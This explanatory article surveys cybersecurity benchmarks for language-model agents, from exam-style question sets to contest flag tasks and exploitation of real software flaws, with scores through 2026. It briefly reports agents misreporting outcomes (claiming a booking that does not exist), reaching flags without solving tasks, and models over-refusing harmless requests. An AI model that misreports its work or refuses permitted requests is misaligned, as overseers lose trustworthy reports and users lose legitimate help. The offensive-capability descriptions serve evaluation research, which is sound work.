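# Cybersecurity benchmarks for language models and the agent frameworks that run them

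## What is a cybersecurity benchmark for a language model?

A cybersecurity benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring them, used to measure how well a language model can find, exploit, detect or repair weaknesses in computer systems. A language model is a program, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that produces text in response to the text it receives. Because the tasks and scoring rule stay the same, different laboratories can test different models and compare the results. The early benchmarks, from 2023 and 2024, were mostly exam questions and requests for short pieces of code. Most later ones give the model a working computer and a goal, then check whether the model achieved the goal.

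### Flaws, exploits and patches

An example helps keep the basic terms of security apart. Suppose a public library has a self-service kiosk that lends books to anyone who types in an eight-digit card number, unless that member owes a fine. The kiosk's programmer reserved memory for eight digits, stored the record of fines right after it, and never wrote a check on the input's length. Anything a visitor types after the eighth digit overwrites the record of fines.

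That flaw is a vulnerability because it lets someone do what the kiosk should forbid. If a visitor holds down the "1" key long enough, the kiosk freezes. The long string of ones is a proof of concept, an input that shows the vulnerability is real, very often by crashing the program, as it does here. An exploit would make the kiosk lend a book to someone it should turn away. This takes more work, because the extra digits have to set the fine to exactly zero. Some benchmarks count a crash as success, while others require a working exploit, which is usually much harder. Once the kiosk's maker learns of the problem, it can issue a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw, in this case a single line of code that rejects long numbers.

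The flaw is called a zero-day until the maker learns of it, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. After disclosure it becomes an N-day, and it can stay dangerous for years because a patch protects only the kiosks whose owners install it. An N-day comes with a public description and a patch, so people who build tests know the right answer in advance, but a model may have read that answer during training. A zero-day avoids this problem but leaves test builders without a known answer to grade against.

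NIST, the US standards agency, defines *vulnerability* a little more broadly than the kiosk example suggests. Its glossary entry also includes weaknesses in procedures and internal controls, so a librarian who never looks at the card would count. The benchmarks mostly cover software vulnerabilities.

### The four parts of an agentic benchmark

An agentic benchmark tests an agent, which is a language model together with the program that lets it issue commands and read the results over successive turns. The benchmark consists of a task, an environment, the agent and a grader.

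The task states the goal and supplies what the agent starts with. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford benchmark drawn from hacking contests, gives each task a written description and starter files. The description can be a single sentence that names a server and tells the agent to get a secret string from it. The starter files may include a copy of the server's code.

The environment is the computer where the task runs. It is usually a container, an isolated software system that behaves much like a separate machine. Testers can create a container in moments and delete it afterwards, so every run (one attempt by an agent at one task) starts from the same state, and the agent doesn't attack anyone's real system. In Cybench, the agent works in a container with Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with security tools, and the servers it has to attack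 run in other containers on the same network.

A language model can only write text, so an agent combines it with a program, called the scaffold, that runs the commands it writes. The scaffold sends the model the task description, and the model replies with a command, such as one that lists the files in a folder. The scaffold runs the command in the container and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches its limit on turns or text. For example, an agent working on a copy of the library kiosk might open the source code, notice the missing length check, try a long number, read the error message, shorten the number and try again.

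The score therefore applies to the model and scaffold together. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude developer Anthropic, states that evaluating an agent means evaluating both as they work in combination. The same model can do better or worse in a different scaffold.

The grader determines whether, or how far, the run succeeded. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the record of everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. An agent that books flights may report a booking when the database holds no reservation. A grader for the kiosk should therefore check the lending record and ignore the agent's own account. A grader can be a short program, a second language model or a human expert. Programs are cheap and give the same result every time, but they can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. Language models can grade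 free text, but their grades need checking against people's. Human experts cost the most. Programs work well for security tasks because a successful attack tends to produce something definite to check, such as a secret string, a crash or a changed file. Testers still repeat runs, because the same agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time.

### One skill, two uses

Attackers and defenders both have to read unfamiliar code, find the mistake in it and show that the mistake is real. Their work differs only afterwards, when the attacker breaks in and the defender writes a patch. Companies pay for penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on their own systems, because they need an attacker's skill. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that improve attack and defence at the same time, in a continuing arms race.

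Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, ran into this overlap when they tried to separate the two kinds of knowledge. They wrote multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics, then altered models to erase the knowledge those questions covered and keep the rest. In one open model, Yi-34B, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from 45.8% to 29.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on a broad academic exam fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%, but its score on that exam's section on ordinary computer security fell from 84% to 46%. A better method might erase knowledge more selectively, as the team hoped. But they also concluded that erasing security knowledge could hurt defenders as much as attackers, and suggested that vetted professionals keep access to an unaltered model.

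So a high score on finding flaws matters to both camps, which partly explains why such a range of organisations run the tests. Developers test their own models before release, partly because their safety policies base precautions on what a model can do. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test other people's models. Universities build most of the public benchmarks, but private companies also contribute. Staff of Scale AI, a data company, helped to write the WMDP questions. Zhang and colleagues complained in 2024 that nobody else could rerun the contest tests used by the British institute and by OpenAI, because those tests were closed. An advantage of closed tests is that their answers are less likely to end up in a model's training data.

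### Exam questions and code snippets

Some early benchmarks were modelled on exams for people. For *CyberMetric*, Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write four-choice questions from over 100,000 pages of standards, books and research papers. Experts then spent more than 200 hours removing questions with two right answers, outdated answers or references to a missing figure, leaving 10,000. Thirty volunteers took an 80-question version without aids, except for two beginners who turned out to have used GPT-3.5 (92% of their mistakes matched the model's). Experienced participants averaged about 72%, and the best scored 88.75%. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in spring 2024, scored 96.25%.

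That left little room for higher scores, and it was never clear what a higher score would mean. Many of the questions concern facts that a working professional would look up, such as which document recommends a given kind of cryptography. Tihanyi and colleagues themselves warned against drawing conclusions about problem-solving from these questions.

The WMDP questions were harder. In the version with 4,157 questions, 2,225 are about cybersecurity, and about two thirds of those concern the stage at which an attacker looks for flaws and prepares tools, with tasks such as reading low-level machine instructions or analyzing recorded network traffic. GPT-4 got 51.8% of the cybersecurity questions right. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that one with a high score may still be unable to put the knowledge together in the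 right sequence of steps.

Meta, the company behind the Llama models, instead judged what models wrote. In *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) measured two things in seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families. The first was how often the models wrote insecure code. The researchers searched open-source code for insecure passages, using 189 rules that cover 50 known types of weakness. They then asked each model to write code, giving it either the ten lines before an insecure passage or a description of what the passage did, and checked the result with the same rules. On average, the models produced insecure code 30% of the time. Models that were better at programming did so more often, perhaps because they had learned more of the insecure practices in their training data.

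The second part consisted of 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, covering ten categories of attacker behaviour from a standard industry catalogue. Other language models judged whether each reply would help an attacker. On average, the tested models complied with 53% of the requests.

Both markers were fairly accurate in hand checks. Of the code that the rules flagged, 96% was insecure, and the rules caught 79% of the insecure code. For the judges of attack requests, the figures were 94% and 84%. But the tests themselves were limited. The rules look for patterns in a program's text without running it. Each model got one reply, with no chance to test its code and correct it. Nobody checked whether the pieces would combine into a working attack, which Bhatt and colleagues listed among their limitations. The compliance figure also depends on both a model's willingness to help and its ability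 to do so. Code Llama helped more often than Llama 2, and the team could only guess whether this was because it programmed better or because it had received less safety training.

A further problem was that the same request can be harmless or malicious, depending on the user's intent. A script that encrypts a home directory, for example, can be used to protect the owner's privacy or to hold the files to ransom. The next version of the suite, *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), therefore added harmless requests that sound suspicious. It defined the false refusal rate as the share of harmless requests that a model refuses because it mistakes them for dangerous ones. A model that refuses everything looks perfectly safe when tested only on attack requests, but its false refusal rate shows that it refuses harmless requests too.

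### From answers to actions

CyberSecEval 2 also included an early test of whether a model could exploit flaws in software. The paper argued that question tests measure how well a model retrieves information, and that a test should make the model demonstrate the ability itself. It used small, randomly generated programs of about 100 lines, each with a planted flaw. Because the programs were new, no model could have memorised the answers. Most models failed to solve the test cases completely, and those that programmed better scored higher.

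Three months later, in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama 3 405B attempt the phases of a simulated ransomware attack on a Windows virtual machine, which is a software imitation of a whole computer. The model made limited progress and failed to exploit the machine effectively or keep its access. Wan and colleagues noted that they had given it no extra tools or elaborate scaffold, so the result is only a lower bound on what the model could do. They also gave the model to human volunteers as an assistant in hacking exercises, and found no statistically significant gain in completed attacks over people with a search engine.

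Two results from 2024 best illustrate the reason for the change. GPT-4o beat every human participant on CyberMetric's 80 questions. Zhang and colleagues put GPT-4o inside an agent and gave it 40 professional-level contest tasks. Without hints, neither it nor any of the seven other models they tested solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Many people who pass security exams would also fail a hard contest task, because an exam tests knowledge of facts and not the ability to find a flaw nobody has pointed out. Agents have since solved tasks that took the fastest human teams far longer than 11 minutes, and the 2024 exam scores could not have predicted whether they would.

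Question tests are still used. They are quick and cheap to run, and they help to compare small models trained specially for security work, as in *RedSage* (2026), which uses CyberMetric. Meta's series also returned to the format with *CyberSOCEval* (2025), which consists of questions about real reports on malicious software and on attackers' methods. A question may have several right options, and the stricter of the benchmark's two scores gives credit only for choosing all of them and no others, according to *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025). Most work on measuring how well a model can attack or defend a computer now uses the four kinds of test below.

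| Kind of test | What the agent must do | How the grader decides |
|---|---|---|
| Contest tasks | Get a secret string, the flag, out of a small target built for the purpose | Compares the submitted string with the real flag |
| Real software flaws | Trigger or exploit a vulnerability in software that people actually use | Runs the agent's input and looks for the crash or the forbidden effect, often on both the flawed and the patched version |
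| Networks | Move through several simulated machines to a set goal, such as a protected file | Counts the stages completed, or checks whether the agent reached the goal |
| Defensive work | Detect or explain an attack, or find and patch a flaw | Compares answers with a key; for a patch, repeats the old attack and runs the software's own tests |

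## How do hacking competitions become tests?

Security professionals and hobbyists have competed in capture-the-flag contests (CTFs) since the 1990s. In the usual format, the organisers publish a set of puzzles worth different numbers of points. For each puzzle, they hide a secret string called a flag, often a phrase in curly brackets, in a program, website or file that they have deliberately made insecure. A team that finds the weakness can read the flag and submit it for points.

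Competition organisers and people who test language models both have to mark thousands of answers without reading the work behind them. A flag is a string too arbitrary to guess, so a short program can grade a run by comparing the submitted flag with the correct one.

A correct flag doesn't show how the agent got it, though. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) raises this concern about training in particular, because some researchers train new agents on runs that ended in a correct flag without examining the steps that led to it.

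### High-school and university puzzles

The first interactive benchmark of this kind was InterCode-CTF. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) took 100 tasks from picoCTF, a contest that Carnegie Mellon University runs for school pupils. Each task consists of an instruction, some files and a hidden flag. The tasks are easy for people who know the field. Zhang and colleagues report that the benchmark's makers needed an average of 3.5 minutes per task. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 in 2023.

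By the end of 2024, agents were solving so many of the tasks that the test had little room left to measure progress. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported that an agent combining two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, solved 81 of 85 tasks (95%) with five runs at each. The team had dropped twelve tasks that depended on unavailable internet resources, two that required looking at images, and one whose flag no longer matched its website. GPT-4 in the original, simpler scaffold solved 40 of the same 85 tasks with one run each, which is 47%, compared with 40% of the full 100. Removing tasks therefore accounts for about seven points of the apparent rise since 2023. The agent also submitted nine correct flags when the team told it to answer without solving anything, a possible sign of contamination (the presence of a test's tasks or answers in a model's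 training data).

InterCode-CTF is still useful for testing weaker models. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026), for example, applies it to small models that people can run on their own computers.

*NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) moved up to university level. By publication, the team had validated 200 puzzles, dating from 2017 to 2023, out of an archive of 568 from CSAW, an annual contest at New York University. Some old puzzles only run on outdated versions of other software, and others have lost files, so the team checked by hand that each puzzle was still solvable and packed the servers into containers. A small data file for each task holds the name, description, list of starter files, server address and flag. The agent sees all of these except the flag.

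The first experiments gave five models five attempts at each task. GPT-4 solved 10 of the 200 tasks, as calculated from its success rates by category, while Mixtral and Llama 3 solved none. Claude 3 scored 1,500 points on the 2022 final, more than the median human team's 1,321, but scored zero in both rounds of 2023. Zhang and colleagues noted that the 2023 contest came after the end of the model's training data, which again suggests contamination. Researchers were still using the benchmark in 2026, when they compared ten models on it.

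Points have another weakness. The puzzle's author sets them before anyone has played, so they record an expert's guess at the difficulty.

### Cybench's 40 tasks

Zhang and colleagues built Cybench to be harder than both earlier benchmarks and to measure difficulty from what human teams had done. They took 40 tasks from four professional-level contests:

- 17 from a 2024 contest by the company HackTheBox, which 4,493 teams entered
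- 12 from two years of SekaiCTF
- 9 from GlacierCTF
- 2 from HKCert, a contest run by a government body in Hong Kong

They favoured contests whose puzzles still worked, were easy to run and came with detailed written solutions. They also used only contests from 2022 or later, to lower the risk of contamination.

Contest puzzles fall into conventional categories, and the three benchmarks mix them very differently.

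| Category | What the solver does | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Recovers a message or key from a flawed cipher | 19 | 52 | 16 |
| Reverse engineering | Works out what a program does without its source code | 27 | 51 | 6 |
| Exploitation | Takes control of a program through a flaw in it | 4 | 39 | 2 |
| Web security | Attacks a flawed website | 2 | 19 | 8 |
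| Forensics | Recovers hidden or deleted information from files, memory or network traffic | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| General or miscellaneous | Anything else, from basic command-line skills to phone apps | 33 | 24 | 4 |

The library kiosk would be an exploitation task, and Cybench has only two of those. A model could fail both and still score 95%. Cryptography tasks make up 40% of the score.

The paper's running example, a task from the Hong Kong contest, involves a website that protects its login with one-time passwords. The agent starts with a copy of the website's code that contains a dummy flag. The real flag exists only on the running server, so the agent has to attack the server as well as read the code. The agent scores 1 if it submits the right flag or if the flag appears in the output of one of its commands, and 0 otherwise.

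A broken task looks like one that is too hard, because every model fails both. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote a solution script for each task that carries out as much of the solution as can be automated and prints the flag. An automatic check runs the script and compares its output with the real flag. The team also read the agents' runs by hand and repaired the test wherever an agent had reached a flag without solving the puzzle.

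### Partial credit

An agent that gets most of the way to the flag scores 0, the same as one that cannot understand the first file. In 2024 most runs scored 0, so Zhang and colleagues divided every task into subtasks, which are questions with short, definite answers. The one-time-password task has five subtasks, which cover the file that contains the login details, the file that contains the vulnerability, two details of the vulnerability, and the flag. The agent gets a limited number of turns and a single answer for each subtask. In the paper's example, GPT-4o failed the question about the vulnerable file but answered the other four correctly, including the one about the flag.

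This gives Cybench three metrics:

- **Unguided performance** is 1 if the agent finds the flag from the task description alone, and 0 if it doesn't.
- **Subtask-guided performance** is 1 if the agent finds the flag after going through the other questions, and 0 if it doesn't.
- **Subtask performance** is the fraction of the questions that the agent answers correctly.

GPT-4o's guided run on the password task therefore scored 1 for subtask-guided performance and 4/5 for subtask performance. Without the questions, it failed the task. The questions reveal much of the solution. For example, the third one includes the name of the file that the second one asks for, so GPT-4o could continue after getting the second one wrong. A guided score measures what an agent can do when someone else has planned the attack.

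### First solve time

Zhang and colleagues measured a task's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve it in the original contest. In Cybench, first solve times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes. The researchers chose tasks so that this time grows by a roughly constant factor from each task to the next harder one.

Not every contest records when each puzzle was first solved, so the researchers reconstructed some of the times. SekaiCTF and GlacierCTF announced each first solve automatically in a chat channel. For HackTheBox, the researchers took the earliest time among the eight teams that had solved every puzzle, although another team may have been quicker on a particular puzzle. The figure for the password task is an educated guess. The organisers announced that four teams had solved it 4 hours 52 minutes into the contest. A second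 batch of puzzles had come out at the 4-hour mark. Because the organisers had labelled the password task easy, the researchers assumed it belonged to that batch and recorded 52 minutes.

First solve time is also counted from when a task opens, even if no team has started on it, so a task that every strong team leaves until late will look harder than it is. Still, first solve time predicted the agents' results well. In unguided runs, no model solved a task with a first solve time over 11 minutes, but 73% of the tasks at or under 11 minutes were solved by at least one model.

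### The scores of 2024

The main experiment gave each of eight models one run per task. An unguided run could last up to 15 turns. In each turn, the model could read up to 6,000 tokens and write up to 2,000, though o1-preview could write more.

| Model | Unguided | Subtask-guided | Subtask performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
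| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |

With only 40 tasks, these gaps are small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven unguided and GPT-4o solved five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored no higher than 20% across four scaffolds, with three attempts per task.

The ranking also depends on the metric. The rankings differ most on subtask performance, where o1-preview did far better than GPT-4o, mostly because it answered more of the questions (78%, against GPT-4o's 49%). When they did answer, o1-preview was right 60% of the time and GPT-4o 58%. An agent that ran out of turns before answering scored 0, the same as one that answered wrongly.

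Zhang and colleagues also tried weighting each task by the logarithm of its first solve time, so that harder tasks counted for more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unguided score dropped to 8.4% because it had solved only easy tasks. The ranking of the models stayed the same apart from a broken tie, since the models that solved harder tasks in 2024 also solved more tasks.

### Cybench in 2026

Cybench stayed difficult for about a year. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, shows most models scoring below 25% through late 2024. The best score reached 82% in November 2025, and most of the increase came in the second half of that year.

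In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved 35 of the 40 Cybench tasks on all ten runs of each. Anthropic left out the other five because its computing set-up couldn't run them. Its older Claude Opus 4.6 also had a perfect score. Cybench is now saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to separate them. Anthropic said Cybench was no longer informative enough about the strongest models, and was considering whether to keep reporting contest-style results at all. It also corrected some of its earlier scores because its grader had been rejecting correct submissions.

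OpenAI's private set of professional-level contest tasks is close to the same point. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists GPT-5.5 at 96.3%. This pass@12 score counts a task as solved if at least one of twelve runs finds the flag, which is a looser standard than Anthropic's.

Cybench's puzzles and their solutions have been public for years, so memorised answers could explain part of the rise, but probably not most of it. Success on Irregular's hard private tasks also rose, from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn. Models can hardly have memorised those answers, because nobody had published them and the tasks avoid overlap with public puzzles. Better scaffolds account for some of the gain, since Irregular changed its scaffolds as well as its models over that period.

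If a successor benchmark is built from newer contests, their solve times will be a less reliable measure of human speed. The rules of the 2026 qualifier for DEF CON, one of the oldest contests, let competitors use language models as long as people directed the work, so a first solve time from such a contest may measure a person and a model together.

### The British institute's four levels

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own private suite of contest tasks, which it sorts into four levels of difficulty: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the conditions at each level.

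| Level | Token budget per run | Runs averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert and apprentice | 2.5 million | 10 for older models, 5 from GPT-5 onwards |
| Practitioner and expert | 50 million | 5 |

In 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner tasks, and no model had completed an expert task before April 2025. In April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks.

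The difference between this 73% and the 17.5% from Cybench's first year can't all be credited to better models. An unguided Cybench run in 2024 could use at most about 120,000 tokens (15 turns of up to 8,000), except with o1-preview. AISI allows around 400 times as many for an expert task. The difficulty levels also reflect AISI's own judgement, and outsiders can't try the tasks to check it.

In April, the suite still had room for higher scores, while Cybench did not. But Mythos Preview may not have been far ahead of its rivals. By June, sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of security benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) discusses.

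### What a puzzle leaves out

A contest player knows, as a real attacker usually does not, that the target has a flaw, that someone can find it within the length of the contest, and that there is a flag at the end. The target is also small, because its author wants people to find the flaw. An attacker can spend weeks on a real program and get nothing.

Puzzles also test one skill at a time. AISI says this is true even of its expert tasks, whereas a real attack can require dozens of steps in a row across several machines and may take human experts days or weeks. In late 2025, Irregular found that models were good at choosing the next command but poor at strategy, a weakness that a benchmark of short, separate puzzles would have missed. In large, realistic environments, the models lost track of what they had already learned about the network and failed to change course when an approach was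 blocked. The newest models of the time had begun to improve, but they still did worse as the chain of steps got longer.

Contest servers also have no defenders, so an agent can make a thousand clumsy attempts without setting off an alarm or getting locked out. On a company's network, the first few might give it away. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that tests of attacking ability move beyond contest tasks and include active defenders. Anthropic has already shifted much of its testing from puzzles to flaws in real software.

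## How is the ability to exploit flaws in real software measured?

An agent shows that it has solved a contest puzzle by finding the flag hidden in it. Flaws in real software have no flag, so anyone building a test from them must first decide what counts as success. For the library kiosk, success could mean freezing the machine, borrowing a book despite a fine, or making the kiosk run the attacker's own program. The choice greatly affects the scores. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored over 80% on a benchmark that asks for a crash and under 15% on one that asks for a working exploit.

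### A crash that the patch prevents

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, including the video tool FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs programs on huge numbers of random inputs to find failures, found the flaws. It keeps the input that triggered each flaw and later checks whether the developers have fixed the program. The researchers used these inputs to find the exact change that repaired each flaw, which gave them the versions of the program just before and just after the repair.

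The agent gets the source code of the flawed version, a runnable copy, and a short description of the flaw (median 24 words). It has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The median project has 387,491 lines of code, so much of the work is finding the flawed code and working out how an input could reach it.

The grader runs the agent's input on both versions, and it must crash the old version but not the repaired one. An input that crashes both has probably hit some other flaw. Both versions contain sanitizers, extra checks that stop a program as soon as it misuses memory. Without sanitizers, a nine-digit card number might overwrite one digit of the fine and cause no visible trouble, but with them the kiosk would stop at the ninth digit.

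The researchers can also vary how much the agent knows:

- **Level 0** gives only the flawed code.
- **Level 1**, the standard task, adds the description.
- **Level 2** adds a record of where in the code the known crash happens.
- **Level 3** adds the patch and the repaired code, which an attacker would have for an N-day.

GPT-4.1 solved 3.5% of the tasks at level 0 and about 9% at level 1.

The first scores, from 2025, were low. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the full set, scoring 17.9% in the OpenHands scaffold with up to 100 turns per task and no extended reasoning (extra text that some models generate before they act). On a random subset of 300 tasks, GPT-5 scored 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with extensive reasoning. Long inputs were the main obstacle. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 solved only around 10% of the tasks whose known triggering input was longer than 100 bytes, which make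 up about two thirds of the benchmark.

About a year later, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* listed GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, at 85.6%, Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8% and GPT-5.5 at 81.8%. Memorized training data may account for some of that rise. In 2025, Wang and colleagues compared four models' success on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training cutoff, and found no statistically significant difference. But only 88 to 142 flaws, depending on the model, were disclosed after the cutoff, too few to reveal a modest effect. The comparison is also hard to repeat with newer models, because the most recent flaw in the set dates from April 2025, probably before their cutoffs.

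Some of the runs that CyberGym counted as failures revealed new vulnerabilities. In 759 cases, the agent's input crashed the repaired version of the program. The researchers tried these inputs on the newest release of each program, and 35 still caused a crash. They traced those crashes to nine unreported vulnerabilities. Other inputs exposed 18 patches that had only partly fixed the original problem. The team then ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the current versions of 431 projects, without vulnerability descriptions, and confirmed 25 more unknown flaws. GPT-5 found 22 and GPT-4.1 found seven, with four in common. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the benchmark predicts ability on real software, since GPT-5 also had the higher CyberGym score. The result supports their view only weakly, because it compares just two models.

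*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach by requiring the agent to discover, trigger and repair each flaw. The benchmark has 920 vulnerabilities in 139 projects.

Both benchmarks depend on sanitizers, so CyberGym is mostly limited to programs in C and C++, where a programmer's mistake can corrupt memory. Sanitizers cannot detect that a website shows one customer another customer's bills, because nothing crashes.

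### A harmful effect on a website

CVE-Bench, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether an agent can exploit flaws in real software. It has 40 tasks drawn from 26 web applications. The name refers to Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number. The agent has to cause a specific harm, such as reading a protected system file or copying out a database, and the best early result was success on 13% of the tasks (Lee and Brumley, *ExploitBench*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) lists CVE-Bench among the tests that the company has retired as saturated.

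*Ulysses* (2026) introduces a newer set, WebExploitGym, with 25 web flaws that became public in 2025 and 2026. A flaw qualifies only if exploiting it produces one of eight effects that a grader can observe. For 11 of the 25, no working exploit is public, so an agent can't rely on a memorized one.

Lee and Brumley consider web flaws fairly easy to build tests for, because an attack on a website tends to succeed or fail in a single step. With flaws that corrupt memory, a crash may be only the first of many stages of an attack.

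### A working exploit

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests the step after the one CyberGym tests. The agent receives an input that already triggers a flaw, along with the source code and a description, and has to turn that input into an exploit that runs unauthorized code. The original version has 898 tasks from three kinds of software: ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), and V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs inside web pages.

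ExploitGym counts a run as a success only if the agent submits the correct flag and a second agent, after reading the record of the run, then decides that the exploit used the flaw named in the task. The environment creates a new flag for each run and stores it where the agent can get it only by running unauthorised code. Lee and Brumley's paper at one point describes ExploitGym as graded by a language model, but this omits the flag check.

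The first results date from May 2026. Each model had one attempt of up to two hours per task, in the scaffold recommended for it. Its developer's safety filters were off, as were the standard defences in the target software. Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17.5%), GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13.4%) and GPT-5.4 solved 54. None of the other four models solved more than 15.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks after turning on the defences that most current software has, such as placing a program's parts at random positions in memory so that an attacker can't predict where they are.

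| Target | Tasks | Mythos Preview | With defences | GPT-5.5 | With defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| All | 898 | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

The defences stopped most of the exploits, so the headline scores are for software that is easier to attack than software on a well-maintained computer. The models' ranking also depends on the target. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the kernel, which the researchers consider the hardest of the three targets.

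The highest possible score is unknown because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit and the researchers don't have a reference solution for every task. The runs in their paper, including some with a six-hour limit, together solved 239 tasks.

GPT-6 Astra has since passed that figure by itself. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 42.4%, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. The version of Claude Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards scored 30.4%. OpenAI used a revised benchmark of 869 tasks, so 42.4% is about 368 tasks. It limited tokens but not time, and the agents had no internet access. This setup makes it risky to compare the scores directly with those from May or with the 39.5% that Neowin reports for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which would put that model well ahead of the newer Sol.

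### ExploitBench's sixteen flags

ExploitGym, like an unguided Cybench run, gives no credit for partial progress. Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench to record how far each agent gets. It covers 41 known flaws in V8, all reported since 2024. They chose V8 because it runs on billions of devices and its developers have spent years making it hard to attack. Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a flaw of this kind, even if the flaw is already public.

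The agent gets the source code, a description and the patch, so it doesn't have to discover the flaw. V8 keeps its normal defences, including the V8 sandbox, which isolates the memory that web programs use so that damage there doesn't spread to the rest of the process.

The benchmark divides progress toward a full exploit into 16 flags, grouped in five tiers, with tier 1 the highest. Each flag is a yes-or-no mark for something the agent has shown it can do, unlike a contest flag. The table covers three of the nine models tested in May 2026. For each tier, it gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model earned at least one flag.

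| Tier | What the agent has shown | Flags | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | It can make V8 run the faulty code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| 4 | The flaw has an effect, such as a crash, that tells the old version from the repaired one | 3 | 37 | 27 | 23 |
| 3 | It controls some of the memory inside the wall | 4 | 35 | 13 | 16 |
| 2 | It can locate, read or change memory outside the wall | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
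| 1 | It can redirect the program, or run code of its own | 2 | 18 | 1 | 0 |

Success at Tier 5 is weak evidence of skill, because the patch shows the agent which lines are faulty. Many patches also include a test that triggers the flaw, which helps with Tier 4 as well.

For the three upper tiers, the grader gives the agent's program a challenge with an unpredictable answer. To test whether the program can read memory, for example, the grader puts a new random number at some location, gives the program the location, and checks the number it returns. A program that only prints a success message gets no credit. The grader runs three rounds, each with new numbers and a new memory layout, and gives credit only if the program passes all three. An answer copied from a published exploit therefore fails, as does one that worked once by luck. Lee and Brumley reviewed the runs and found 429 submissions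 that contained a fixed memory address, none of which had earned credit that way.

Each run can last up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley chose to limit turns rather than time or money because connection speed and price don't reflect a model's skill. Every model gets three runs per flaw, and its result combines the flags from all three, so it can earn one flag in the first run and another in the third. The score describes the best a model can do, and a single run will often do worse. On the typical flaw where Mythos Preview reached the top, it did so in two of its three runs.

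Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws. None of the eight publicly available models did so on any flaw in the main test, although GPT-5.5 succeeded once in OpenAI's own scaffold. Four of the eight rarely got past a crash. The other four often gained control inside V8's sandbox but almost never escaped it. Their results depended heavily on the kind of flaw. They did best on mistakes in how V8 handles WebAssembly, a compact format for programs on web pages, and worst on mistakes in its compiler, which translates web programs into machine instructions while they run. Mythos Preview ran its own code on flaws of both kinds.

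Lee and Brumley doubt that longer runs would have helped the public models. If turns had been the problem, most of the failed runs would have used all 300, and they didn't. But at least one later model did need more turns. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on a newer set of V8 flaws under the 300-turn limit and 11.5% with looser limits.

### From 18 flaws to all 41

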